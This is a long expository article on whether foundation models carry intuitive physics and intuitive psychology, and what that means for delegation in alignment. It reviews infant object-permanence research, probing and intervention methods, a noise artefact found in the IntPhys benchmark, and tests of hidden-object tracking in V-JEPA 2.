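# Intuitive physics and intuitive psychology in foundation models, and what alignment can rest on them

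## What common sense assumes and how a model could carry it

In artificial intelligence research, common sense means the everyday knowledge about objects and people that a speaker takes for granted in a listener. The instruction "clear the table before the guests arrive" gives only an action and a deadline, and the speaker leaves the rest to the listener. A glass standing on the tablecloth tips over if someone pulls the cloth. The keys that were on the table a minute ago are still there, under a napkin that fell on them. The half-written letter beside the plates matters to someone, so it should not be thrown out with the paper napkins. The guests used the back door last time and do not know that it is now locked. Nobody would explain any of this to a person. Whether people can leave as much unsaid to an AI system depends on what the system has learned about objects and people, and on whether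 that knowledge affects its behaviour.

Psychologists use the term "intuitive theory" for the untaught working model a person uses to explain and predict some part of the world. Intuitive physics is the everyday understanding of how objects persist, move, support and block one another, and it covers the glass and the keys. Intuitive psychology, or theory of mind, is the everyday understanding that people act on their goals and beliefs and weigh the drawbacks of their actions, and it covers the letter and the locked door. These models are called theories because they apply to unfamiliar cases. Someone who had only memorised that glasses on pulled cloths tip over would be stuck if the glass were glued down, or if the cloth were silk and pulled very fast, whereas someone with a working model of support and friction could at least make a sensible guess.

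### Where the idea comes from

Researchers have wanted machines with this kind of knowledge for about as long as the field has existed. McCarthy (1959) made common sense a research topic in *Programs with Common Sense*. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) argued that an intelligent program needs "a general representation of the world" through which to interpret its inputs, and they planned to write that representation in logic. In 1978 Hayes proposed that a committee of researchers do this for all of everyday physics, one cluster of concepts at a time, such as liquids, support, or inside and outside, but the committee never met. The job was enormous, and general statements about the effects of actions kept turning out to have exceptions that nobody had thought of.

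Developmental psychologists studied the same knowledge by asking what infants know before anyone teaches them. Kinzler and Spelke (2007), in *Core systems in human cognition*, argued that human knowledge grows from a few separate systems, each with its own principles. Under the system for objects, infants expect objects to move as connected wholes (cohesion), travel on unbroken and unobstructed paths (continuity), and affect each other's motion only when they touch (contact). They do not apply these principles to agents, which they expect to pursue goals by efficient means. The systems are also limited. For example, infants can track only about three objects at a time. Spelke, in *Precis of What Babies Know*, later counted at least six systems, for places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry.

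Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016), in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, brought the two lines of work together. They described intuitive physics and intuitive psychology as "start-up software" that lets a child learn new tasks quickly, and they took no position on whether it is innate. They doubted that neural networks would learn it from prediction alone. They wrote that a network with enough examples might approximate an infant's judgements about agents without learning anything general about goals, and would then fail when the scene or the goal changed. Foundation models, large networks that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many uses, have since been trained mostly by prediction, so experiments can now test this doubt.

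### Kinds of model and stages of training

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a network learns to predict parts of its data from other parts. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from those before it (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Developers then fine-tune the pretrained network on examples of instructions and good responses, adjust it toward answers that human raters prefer, and train it to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

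Where a model's common sense comes from affects which cases it covers. A model may leave a letter on the table because it learned from millions of stories and emails in which people care about their letters, or because a rater once marked down an answer that threw a letter away. Training on ratings reaches the cases somebody thought to include and whatever the network generalises from them, but nobody thinks of most of the things people leave unsaid.

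Five kinds of model matter here, and they would show knowledge of the keys in quite different ways.

| Kind of model | Input | Output | A sign that it keeps track of the keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Text | Text | It completes "the keys are" with "under the napkin" |
| Vision-language model | Images and text | Text | It answers a question about a series of photographs of the table |
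| Video predictor | Video with hidden or future parts missing | The missing parts, as pixels, tokens or learned features | Its prediction for the lifted napkin includes keys |
| Video generator | A text prompt or an opening image | A new video | The keys are there when a hand in the video lifts the napkin |
| Robot policy | Camera images, often with an instruction | Movements | The arm lifts the napkin off the keys before it wipes |

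These kinds of model overlap. A vision-language model that chooses actions, such as robot commands, is a vision-language agent and can serve as a robot policy. Some video predictors output only learned features, which people can't view as images, so researchers have to measure the prediction's error instead of looking for the keys in a picture.

### Three senses of "carry"

Saying that a model "has" common sense can mean that it answers correctly, that it represents the relevant state of the world internally, or that it uses that state when it acts. A model can do one of these without doing all three, and *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives definitions that show where they differ.

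Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. Let *w* be the real state of the living room and *x* the camera image of it. The network turns *x* into internal activations *z*, and then turns *z* into motor commands *y*. Let *m* be a simplified description of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan. The network represents *m* if some simple function *g*, typically a linear one, recovers it from the activations, so that *g*(*z*) ≈ *m* across the rooms and positions of interest. *g* must be simple because a complicated enough function could compute *m* itself, even if the network had not. For the network to also use *m*, some aspect of the output, such as whether the robot turns left, must follow from *g*(*z*). If someone alters the position represented inside the network, the turn should change to match.

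A system can answer correctly without an internal representation of the situation. As Li and colleagues point out, a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and it would be odd to say that the program had a model of the game. A language model could likewise answer that the keys are on the napkin because that was the last location in the story, but this shortcut fails if the story goes on to mention a drawer. Philosophers disagree about whether machine understanding requires internal representations. A framework by Huili Chen and colleagues (2026), which Keller and Eisenmann describe, distinguishes ability-based accounts, on which good performance is enough, from model-based accounts, which require suitable internal representations.

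A model can also represent something without using it. Suppose half of the activations encode the position on the floor plan, but the later layers take input only from the other half. Anyone who inspected the network would find the position, but it would not affect where the robot went. Real models show something like this gap. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), the task was to identify which capabilities a user's request calls for, on three separate scales. For 29.6% of 920 requests, a classifier reading the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, got all three labels right while the model's stated answer did not. The reverse happened for 3.6%. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) reports a similar gap for geometric relations. Correcting for the model's preference for certain answer words narrowed that gap but did not close it.

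In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model 400 patient cases, of which 144 were dangerous. The model flagged 65 of the 144, or 45%. A classifier using the model's activations scored 98.2% at separating dangerous from harmless cases (the chance that it ranks a random dangerous case above a random harmless one). Basu and colleagues subtract one figure from the other and report a 53-point gap, but the two figures measure different things. Also, 132 of the 144 dangerous cases came from a set of 200 written by a physician, and only 12 came from a set of 200 real patient messages. A classifier that only told the two sets apart would score about 83%. The gap is therefore probably real but smaller than the reported figure suggests.

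A system that uses a representation well may still be unable to build a new one. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) imagines two systems that hold the same map of six connected places and run the same route-finding procedure on it, so they agree on every question about routes. Then both receive reports about a new set of passages between the six places, and only one can turn the reports into a new map. No test on the old map would have told them apart. Similarly, a robot that handles one dining room perfectly may be unable to build a representation of the state of another.

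The distinction between explicit and applied knowledge applies across all of these. Explicit knowledge is what a model states when asked directly, and applied knowledge is what it uses unprompted in a prediction or an action. For example, a robot's language component may answer that the letter is important, and the arm may still drop it in the bin a few seconds later.

### Four research tools

Violation of expectation is a test that compares surprise at a possible event with surprise at a matched impossible one. Psychologists developed it for infants, who cannot answer questions but look longer at some events than at others. *Probing Physics Knowledge Using Tools from Developmental Psychology* (2018) was an early attempt to apply it to neural networks. For example, two films can both end with a hand lifting a napkin from a bare table. The ending is possible in the first film, where there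 were never any keys, but impossible in the second, where the napkin was placed over a set of keys. A model's surprise can be measured as its prediction error or as −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to what happened. If the model gave the bare table a probability of 1/2 in the first film and 1/16 in the second, its surprise was 1 bit and 4 bits respectively. Because the endings match, the difference must come from what happened earlier. Greater surprise at the impossible film is evidence of object permanence, the expectation that an object still exists when it is out of sight, but not of how the model would act.

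In a false-belief task, the right answer depends on a character's mistaken belief rather than on the facts. Psychologists introduced the task for children in 1983. In a dinner party version, a guest used the back door last week, the host has since locked it and told nobody, and the question is which door the guest will try tonight. The facts suggest the front door, because the back one is locked, but the correct answer is the back door, because the guest believes it still opens. A good test adds a second story in which the host messages the guest about the lock, which changes the correct answer to the front door. A model that answers "back" both times is following the familiar pattern of the story. This is a serious worry with language models because their training data very likely included the classic versions, so some researchers write new ones by hand.

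A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal activations. Suppose a researcher writes a thousand short stories, half with the keys left under a napkin and half with them left in a drawer. The researcher runs the model on each story, saves the activations *z* from one layer, and fits weights *v* and a constant *b* so that *v*·*z* + *b* is positive for the napkin and negative for the drawer. If this also works on stories not used in the fitting, the activations contain the location. But if only the napkin stories contain the word "napkin", the same simple classifier could work from the raw text, and Li and colleagues would not count the representation as learned. Every story should therefore mention both places. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that even a clean success shows only that the information is available, not that the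 model uses it. A failure shows even less, because the probe itself may be at fault. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a model chose competently between two actions while the probe did no better than simple baselines, and a follow-up found that the probe's design had made it insensitive to the identity of the labels.

To test whether a model relies on information it encodes, researchers use causal intervention, which means changing the model's internal activations to see whether its output changes as predicted. In the example, they would take the part of the activations that encodes the location in a drawer story and copy it into the model while it processes a napkin story. If the model's next step changes from "lift the napkin" to "open the drawer", and its treatment of the glass and the letter stays the same, the model was using the location. The best-known real case is Othello-GPT, a network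 trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that when researchers altered the network's internal record of the board, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Li and colleagues add that the network also relies on brittle rules of thumb, so its board representation explains only part of its play.

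Interventions can mislead as well. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish showing that a component matters from explaining what it does, and one intervention may fit several explanations. They also note that when researchers switch off part of a language model, later parts can partly compensate, so a small effect does not prove that the part was unused. Finding information in a network also does not by itself let researchers control how the network uses it. When Basu and colleagues pushed the activations in the direction that separated detected hazards from missed ones, their strongest setting corrected 19 of 79 misses and undid 4 of 65 correct detections.

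### Delegation

Delegation means relying on a model's own understanding of a matter that nobody specifies or checks. A host who tells a household robot to put the letter in the drawer has specified what to do with it, and a host who goes through the bin afterwards has checked. A host who says only "clear the table" and never looks in the bin has delegated the letter to the robot. Alignment schemes, the methods by which developers try to make AI systems do what people intend, delegate whenever they count on a model to fill in what an instruction leaves out. The host needs the robot to carry common sense in the sense of using it, because a robot that can explain why letters matter is no help if that knowledge has no effect on its arm. Li and colleagues also suspect that general-purpose networks have at best local world models, which guide the output in some situations and not in others. If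 that is right, a robot's good record with dinner tables is weak evidence about what it will do with the papers on a desk.

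## Objects out of sight: what infants expect and what models expect

A robot looking for the keys under the napkin has to treat them as still there while its cameras cannot see them. Psychologists long disagreed about when children begin to do this. Jean Piaget noticed that infants under about eight months do not reach for a toy just covered with a cloth, and concluded that object permanence develops slowly, as infants act on things. But reaching under a cloth also takes planning and some control of the hands, and an infant who lacks either could fail. Violation-of-expectation tests avoid this problem because they only require an infant to look.

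### The rotating screen and the falling ball

Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985), in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, showed infants a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. They repeated the movement until the infants habituated, meaning that they lost interest and looked away sooner. They then placed a box where the rising screen would hide it. The screen either stopped when it reached the hidden box (the possible event) or carried on through the space where the box stood (the impossible event). The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event.

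The infants had already grown bored of the full swing, so any who had forgotten the box should have looked longer at the shortened swing, which was new. They looked longer at the full swing instead, which suggests that they remembered the box and expected it to block the screen. The experiment therefore tests solidity (two objects cannot occupy the same space) together with object permanence. *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants* (Baillargeon, 1987) reports the same preference in the 4 1/2-month-olds and in the 3 1/2-month-olds who habituated quickly. Control experiments without a box supported the same interpretation.

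In 1992 Spelke and colleagues used a falling ball to test whether four-month-olds expect objects to be solid. *Object individuation in young infants* (Wilcox and Baillargeon, 1998) describes the procedure. The infants saw a ball held above a slightly wider gap in a raised surface. The experimenters raised a screen to hide the gap, dropped the ball behind it, and removed the screen to show the ball on the floor below. After habituation, they repeated this with a smaller ball, which could fit through the gap, and a larger ball, which could not. The infants looked longer when the larger ball appeared on the floor.

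Infants expect only some of what adults expect of a hidden object. In *Early knowledge of object motion*, Spelke, Katz and colleagues (1994) found that infants of 6 and 10 months, like 4-month-olds in earlier work, inferred that a hidden object would follow a connected and unobstructed path. A ball that vanished in one place and appeared in another violated their expectations. Infants of 4 and 6 months showed no sign of inferring that the path would also be smooth, as inertia requires, so a ball that changed direction behind a screen for no reason apparently did not violate their expectations.

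### What longer looking shows

Critics have explained the rotating-screen result without assuming that infants know the hidden box is still there. Infants who have only partly taken in an event often prefer to keep looking at it, and they turn to new events later. If some infants were still at the earlier stage after habituation, they would look longer at the screen's full swing because it was familiar, whether or not they remembered the box.

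In *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000) tested whether infants' attention depends on an event's impossibility or its familiarity. They habituated 36 infants to one of three events: a full swing with no block, a shortened swing up to a block, or a full swing that seemed to pass through a block. Every infant then watched all three, plus a shortened swing with no block, so the impossible event was familiar to some infants and new to others. If its impossibility held their attention, it should have done so in every group. The researchers concluded that preferences for novelty and familiarity determined how long the infants looked.

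Baillargeon's control experiments are one reply to the familiarity explanation. The full swing was just as familiar to infants who never saw a box, so a simple preference for it should have appeared in them too. But removing the box also changes how much there is to look at, so the control does not settle the question. The evidence also now comes from more than one apparatus. The falling-ball experiment involves a different movement, and *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which infants also explored objects that had behaved impossibly. A familiarity preference could explain any one of these results, but each would need a separate explanation.

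Even if infants have the expectation, they may be unable to use it. Hood, Carey and Prasada (2000), in *Predicting the outcomes of physical events*, found that two-year-olds failed to show knowledge of solidity or support when they had to predict an event's outcome. These children were about 20 months older than the infants in the falling-ball experiment. Looking may measure something weaker than knowledge, such as a sense that an ending is odd once it is in view, or toddlers may have the knowledge but be unable to use it yet to guide a search. A similar gap between responses and reasoning can persist into adulthood. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that adults respond to solidity automatically even when their explicit reasoning disagrees. Tests of models have the same problem, since a model can register an impossible ending without being able to predict the right one.

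### Inborn or learned

Hood and colleagues describe the core knowledge hypothesis as the view that some knowledge of objects is innate or emerges very early, and that it structures how people represent objects throughout life. Baillargeon, Li and colleagues (2009) make the stronger claim that this knowledge is innate, though in their account it gives infants only a "shallow causal framework" for events.

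The main argument for innateness is that infants detect some violations involving screens, containers and covers at two and a half months, when they have hardly had the chance to learn the outcome of each kind of event separately. A defender of learning can answer that infants could learn a single regularity, that things persist through every blink and turn of the head, and apply it to containers they had never seen. Infants come to expect inertia later, which fits either view. Inertia may lie outside core knowledge, or it may be harder to learn because the things infants watch are constantly slowing down, bouncing and being pushed.

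To test whether expectations about objects can be learned from experience, experimenters can build a network with no built-in knowledge of objects, choose exactly which videos it learns from, and give it a version of the infants' test. They cannot run the equivalent experiment on infants, because it would require raising them without objects.

### From looking time to a surprise score

For video models, prediction error usually takes the place of looking time. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, write the error in a general form, which for a video without actions comes to

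*S*(*x*) = *d*( *p*(*f*_C(*x*)), *f*_T(*x*) ).

Here *x* is the video, *f*_C turns its first part into features, *p* predicts the features of what follows, *f*_T computes the features of what actually followed, and *d* is a distance, often the average absolute difference. The surprise score for a matched pair is the error on the impossible video minus the error on the possible one. If the errors are 0.42 and 0.37, the score is 0.05, and the model gets the pair right because the score is positive. Random guessing would get 50% of pairs right on average.

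Many things besides physics affect prediction error. A patterned ball is harder to predict than an empty floor, so a model could get a pair right because the impossible video happened to end with the ball. The IntPhys benchmark, which Riochet and colleagues introduced in 2018, deals with this by using four videos for each scene. In a simple version, a screen comes down at the end to reveal what is behind it:

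| | Ends with a ball behind the screen | Ends with nothing behind the screen |
|---|---|---|
| **A ball rolls behind the screen** | Possible | Impossible |
| **Nothing rolls behind the screen** | Impossible | Possible |

Each opening and each ending appears once in a possible video and once in an impossible one. Call the openings *A* and *B* and their proper endings *a* and *b*, and suppose that a model's error were only the sum of a part *u* from the opening and a part *v* from the ending. The total for the impossible videos minus the total for the possible ones would be

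[*u*(*A*) + *v*(*b*) + *u*(*B*) + *v*(*a*)] − [*u*(*A*) + *v*(*a*) + *u*(*B*) + *v*(*b*)] = 0.

A model that was merely worse at predicting balls would get one pair right and the other wrong, scoring 50%. A model can score higher only if its error depends on how the ending fits the opening. The design cannot remove other cues that depend on the combination of opening and ending, and the original IntPhys turned out to contain one.

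### The 98% result and the hidden cut

Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, applied the test to V-JEPA, a video predictor from Meta. V-JEPA is trained on videos with parts masked out, and it predicts learned features of those parts rather than their pixels. Without training on the test, it picked out the impossible video in 98% of IntPhys pairs. It scored 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two other benchmarks. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two multimodal language models of the time, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, did little better than untrained networks. The language models gave no prediction error to measure, so Garrido and colleagues showed them both videos and asked which was impossible.

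Garrido and colleagues took the results as a challenge to the idea that core knowledge has to be hardwired. A V-JEPA model trained on only 128 hours of video scored above chance on IntPhys. An infant of two and a half months who is awake eight hours a day has been awake for about 600 hours in total. V-JEPA also equalled or beat people on every property in a separate IntPhys test set.

The 98% figure no longer supports much of this. *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues, 2026) found that the impossible hidden-object videos in IntPhys were made by joining the start of one computer-rendered video to the end of another. Each render has its own faint noise, one or two grey levels out of 255, so the noise changes at the join. If the join comes while a screen hides the object, this change can appear seconds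 before the screen falls and reveals anything impossible. Only the impossible videos contain joins, so the four-video design does not cancel out their effect.

Villar-Corrales and colleagues wrote a detector that looks only at the static background. It finds the first frame at which the two videos of a pair differ, and marks as impossible whichever background changes more at that point. The detector has no notion of an object, but it got 99.8% of the 6,480 pairs right. They then built IntPhys v1.1, copying pixels across wherever the two videos differed by no more than three grey levels. The physical events stayed as they were, while most models' scores fell sharply:

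| System | Original IntPhys | IntPhys v1.1 | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background-noise detector | 99.8% | – | – |
| V-JEPA 2, "huge" size | 87.3% | 69.4% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2, "giant" size | 64.3% | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 92.4% | 64.6% | 47.2% |
| JEP-AV, "large" size | 98.4% | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| AVJ-WM | 99.4% | 70.8% | 49.0% |

V-JEPA 2 and 2.1 are successors to V-JEPA. JEP-AV is a newer Meta network that takes in video and sound, and AVJ-WM is a predictor built on it. The table does not include the model that scored 98%, but its score would probably fall too, since the scores of related models did. The comparison with people is also weaker, because a viewer is unlikely to notice a change of one grey level.

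Even after the correction, a score of 70% on IntPhys v1.1 reflects some sensitivity to what happens to objects, since guessing would give between about 49% and 51%. The evidence from GRASP and InfLevel does not depend on the IntPhys cuts. For object permanence on InfLevel, a V-JEPA model scored 72.1%, compared with 52.5% for untrained networks. A network can therefore learn from video alone part of what infants expect, so built-in principles are unnecessary for that part, although infants may learn it differently. The claim about 128 hours is much weaker because it rests on the original IntPhys.

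V-JEPA's strengths also differ from those of infants. Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA did not significantly outperform untrained networks on solidity in either GRASP or InfLevel, though infants respond to solidity at four or five months. On inertia, which infants grasp later, V-JEPA showed a small but significant gain (62.0% against 54.3%). The tests are too unlike the infant experiments for a close comparison, but a system that had acquired core knowledge would probably have shown a gain on solidity.

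### What else raises prediction error

Hristov and colleagues tested the surprise score on a scene much like the falling-ball experiment. They rendered a sphere falling toward either a solid platform or an opening, and in each case the sphere either stopped at platform height or kept falling. Across 256 arrangements, V-JEPA 2 had a higher average error when the sphere stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it, perhaps because a sudden stop is harder to predict than a continued fall. The surprise score was therefore positive over the opening, where stopping is impossible, and negative on the platform, where falling through is impossible.

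They also tried a single cut-off, above which a video would count as impossible. They fitted it on separate scenes, and it was 80.7% accurate for openings and 27.1% for platforms, or 53.9% overall. It wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible videos as impossible. A robot that used this cut-off to notice when something had gone wrong would often be interrupted by ordinary events.

Appearance also affected prediction error. In videos of colliding objects, another V-JEPA 2 model usually had a higher error on a single frozen frame than on the moving original, even though nothing can violate physics in a frozen frame. Shifting all the colours in a video lowered the error. These results raise the same dispute as infant looking times, with prediction difficulty in place of familiarity. Researchers can investigate it further in networks than in infants because they can vary one feature of a video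 thousands of times.

*Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models* (Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, 2026) tested V-JEPA on videos that were mirrored, turned upside down or run backwards. A falling ball is still physically possible in a mirror image, but turning the video upside down or running it backwards makes the motion impossible while keeping similar low-level patterns of movement. On GRASP, V-JEPA's error rose for upside-down and reversed videos but not for mirror images, as expected if the network had learned about gravity and inertia. On IntPhys, it rose for the mirror images instead. V-JEPA may respond to gravity in some kinds of scene, but its response does not carry over reliably to others.

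Some evidence points the other way. *GEOPHYS* (2026) compares frame-by-frame signals from video models with brain recordings from adults. In adults, an electrical signal called contralateral delay activity grows with the number of objects held in mind, and it shifts quickly when an object disappears or multiplies behind a screen. *GEOPHYS* reports that the models' signals rose after one object went behind a screen and two came out, much as the brain signal did. The resemblance is suggestive, but a signal that simply followed the number of objects in view could rise in the same way, because two objects are visible afterward instead of one.

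### IntPhys 2 and current models

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) made a harder test, *IntPhys 2*, before anyone had reported the flaw in the first one. Its 1,416 videos show realistic scenes in which objects go out of sight, either behind obstacles or because the camera turns away and back. They test permanence, solidity, continuity and immutability (objects keep their shape and structure). Each scene again has four videos. In one example, a silver ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick on it. The ball can roll straight on only if the brick is absent.

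Bordes and colleagues showed people ten ordinary videos and then had them rate the plausibility of others. The majority vote of three raters was correct for 96.4% of the main set and 92.4% of a separate held-out set. V-JEPA 2 scored 57.5% on the main set, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the multimodal language models, scored 55.6%. The models' scores are inflated because Bordes and colleagues ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported each one's best result. Villar-Corrales and colleagues chose settings on separate development videos and got 53.8% for V-JEPA 2 of the same size, which is within the range expected from guessing.

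Newer language models score much higher. Villar-Corrales and colleagues cite 77.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 74.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, from the Center for AI Safety's public dashboard. The dashboard's vision tests also cover navigation and mental visualization, according to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. These models judge each video by itself, which is harder than choosing between two matched videos. In 2025, video predictors scored slightly higher than general-purpose models that answer in text, but the general-purpose models now lead by more than 20 points. Garrido and colleagues had warned against concluding from the earlier failures that language models could not acquire intuitive physics.

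An accuracy of 77.4% still means an error on more than one video in five, compared with about one in 28 for the vote of three people. A single person would probably do somewhat worse than the vote, so the real gap may be smaller. The language models' scores also measure explicit knowledge, while the predictors' scores measure applied knowledge. GPT-6 Astra's score therefore does not show that a robot using the same model would look for the keys under the napkin. V-JEPA 2's network may still contain some information about the keys despite its low score. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes of several video models, including video generators, reach between roughly 55% and 68% on IntPhys 2.

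The scoring method affects such comparisons. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) announced three benchmarks, including IntPhys 2 and Minimal Video Pairs. Minimal Video Pairs consists of pairs of nearly identical videos, with one question that has opposite answers for the two. For example, a pair might show the same hand and cup, with the cup falling in only one video. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) explains that a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. A model that always gives the same answer is correct for half of the videos but gets no credit, and one that guesses independently for each video gets 25% on average. Models therefore cannot get credit by relying only on the wording of the question or the general look of the scene. Meta's *Leaderboard* for the three benchmarks keeps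 the answers to the held-out part of IntPhys 2 private so that developers cannot train on them.

### Hidden objects that can be heard

People often use sound to keep track of things they can't see. Someone in the kitchen who hears keys slide off a table in the next room knows roughly where to look. Villar-Corrales and colleagues built IntPhys-X to test physical understanding that requires both sight and hearing. Each item pairs a sound with two silent videos, or a silent video with two sounds, and only one of the two options comes from the same event. In one task the options differ in the number of drum strikes, and in others they differ in timing or in an object's size, material or location.

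On these tasks JEP-AV averaged 65.5% and Gemini 4 Argon 65.3%. With video at 30 frames per second, people scored between 84% and 99% on every task in the benchmark, including the three harder ones described below. The two models had different strengths. JEP-AV scored between 74% and 84% on counting and timing, but was at or below chance on the computer-generated items for size, material and location. Gemini did much better on recordings of real events than on computer-generated ones. On material, for instance, it fell from 79.0% to 58.5%. Villar-Corrales and colleagues suspect that multimodal language models recognise an object and recall how such objects usually sound, without working out anything from the sound itself. Such recall would help with ordinary glasses but would be unreliable for an acrylic one that looks like glass.

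Part of the gap comes from how models receive video. Some get only 1.6 to 5 frames per second. When people watched at about 2 frames per second, their accuracy on the computer-generated timing task fell from 95.0% to 72.1%. Missing frames cannot explain the models' failures on material, because people scored about as well there at the low frame rate as at the high one.

In the three harder tasks, the model first learns what a set of unfamiliar sounds means. One of them, 3-Cups, is a shell game. The model learns which sound goes with which movement of the cups, then hears a sequence of these sounds and chooses the picture showing where the hidden ball ends up. People were right 84.4% of the time. No model beat chance, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 50.8%. On the other two tasks, where a model can succeed by checking or counting individual sounds, Gemini scored 66.1% and 60.9%. In 3-Cups, the order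 of the movements matters, so the model has to update the ball's position at every step. A household robot has to do something similar when it hears someone moving things in a cupboard.

### Producing the right ending

Infants and models can pass a violation-of-expectation test by reacting to an ending they are shown. Zhang and colleagues gave video generators the harder task of producing the ending. Their benchmark, WROP, adapts infant experiments, including those of Baillargeon and colleagues, into 150 families of animated scenes. A model receives the first 60 frames and generates the rest. In one family, two marked boxes close over different objects, swap places and reopen, and each object has to reappear in its own box. In others, a ball reaches a gap too small for it, or an object loses its support.

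Zhang and colleagues did not trust vision-language models to judge the results, so they used human judges. They cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which such models showed systematic deficits in core knowledge and failed to reason about physical transformations. These deficits are a problem for using one model to check another's physics, because the judge may miss the same errors that the generator makes. Current models would be better judges than those of 2025, but the IntPhys 2 scores suggest that even they would often be wrong.

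Twenty raters compared videos from 14 models in pairs, without knowing which model had made which. Zhang and colleagues had trained one of the models, PWM-WROP, on 1.5 million of their own animations. It came first among the four models that directly continue a video, and third overall, behind two commercial systems that were statistically tied. Its rating was 1679.5, against 1723.6 for one of the leaders, so raters would prefer it to that system about 44% of the time. Its videos had a much lower resolution, which probably counted against it. But the 300 test scenes came from the same 150 families as its training data, which included 10,000 examples of boxes swapping places. Its ranking therefore shows that training can improve how a model handles hidden objects in familiar kinds of scene. A test on families left out of the training would show whether the improvement extends to new kinds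 of scene.

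## What video models keep of a hidden object

A surprise score doesn't show what a model predicted behind the screen while the object was hidden. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, examined that prediction directly. They first tested V-JEPA 2 on films of magic tricks, where its prediction error followed the amount of movement rather than the moments that human raters found surprising. A model could fail such a test because it predicts nothing about the hidden coin, or because the error score is too crude to reflect what it predicts.

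V-JEPA 2 has an encoder, which turns the visible patches of a video into features, and a predictor, which uses those features to estimate the features of the missing patches. Xie and Alanwar used Meta's released model unchanged, hid a ball from it, and checked whether the predictor's estimate for the hidden region contained a ball.

### One prediction, two worlds

They rendered simple videos of a ball moving at constant speed along a row. At a chosen moment, they hid the band it was travelling along. They rendered two versions of the hidden band, one in which the ball carries on and one in which it vanishes. Everything outside the band is identical, so the model receives the same input either way and makes a single prediction.

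The encoder then processed each version in full, with nothing hidden. This gave two sets of reference features for the band, one with the ball and one without. If the prediction was closer to the version with the ball, Xie and Alanwar counted the ball as "present" for the model. They did this for 60 scenes at steps of 0.27 seconds, which is two video frames. They also calculated a signed distance:

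*e* = ( ‖*ẑ* − *z*_absent‖ − ‖*ẑ* − *z*_present‖ ) / ‖*z*_present − *z*_absent‖

Here *ẑ* is the prediction, *z*_present and *z*_absent are the two references, and ‖·‖ is the sum of the absolute differences between features. If the references are 10 units apart and the prediction is 9 from "absent" and 7 from "present", then *e* = 0.2. A prediction that matched the "present" reference exactly would score 1, and one halfway between the references would score 0.

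A model might predict a ball by default, so Xie and Alanwar included a control in which the band was hidden but there was never a ball. In another control, a ball left the picture at the moment the band was hidden, which tests whether the model merely predicts a ball somewhere. They also scored a copy of the last visible view, which is what a model would produce if it froze the picture.

### What is left after a third of a second

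The table gives the share of scenes in which V-JEPA 2's prediction counted as "present", by time since the ball was last visible.

| Ball and model size | 0 s | 0.27 s | 0.53 s | 1.07 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving, "large" | 58% | 0% | 3% | 2% |
| Moving, "huge" | 92% | 0% | 18% | 3% |
| Moving, "giant" | 98% | 17% | 10% | 3% |
| No ball, "huge" (control for moving) | 30% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Stationary, "large" | 95% | 25% | 23% | 12% |
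| Stationary, "huge" | 100% | 83% | 63% | 52% |
| Stationary, "giant" | 100% | 12% | 27% | 3% |
| No ball, "huge" (control for stationary) | 67% | 23% | 7% | 0% |

All three model sizes lost the moving ball within about 0.3 seconds but kept a stationary ball in some scenes. For the stationary ball, the huge model averaged 41% from 0.53 seconds onward, the large one 16% and the giant one 13%, compared with at most 7% when there had been no ball. Copying the last view would have scored 97% or 98%, so the predictor kept less of the stationary ball than the last frame contained.

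The ball still left a trace in the huge model's prediction, but the prediction stayed closer to the world without the ball. On a scale where 0 is the world without the ball and 1 is the world with it, the prediction for a moving ball was 0.43 after about half a second and 0.33 after almost three seconds. When there was no ball, it was about 0.14.

Xie and Alanwar also had a box close over the ball, move or stay still, and open again. After half a second in a moving box, the huge model predicted that the ball would be there in 5% of scenes, and after two seconds in none. A linear probe on the encoder's features detected a visible ball with 100% accuracy, and when the box was closed it could tell whether the ball was inside with 91% to 100% accuracy for the full 3.5 seconds tested. The encoder processes the whole clip at once and can draw on the frames in which the ball went in, so this isn't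 quite memory. But the predictor had access to those frames too, and when Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output, it found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that.

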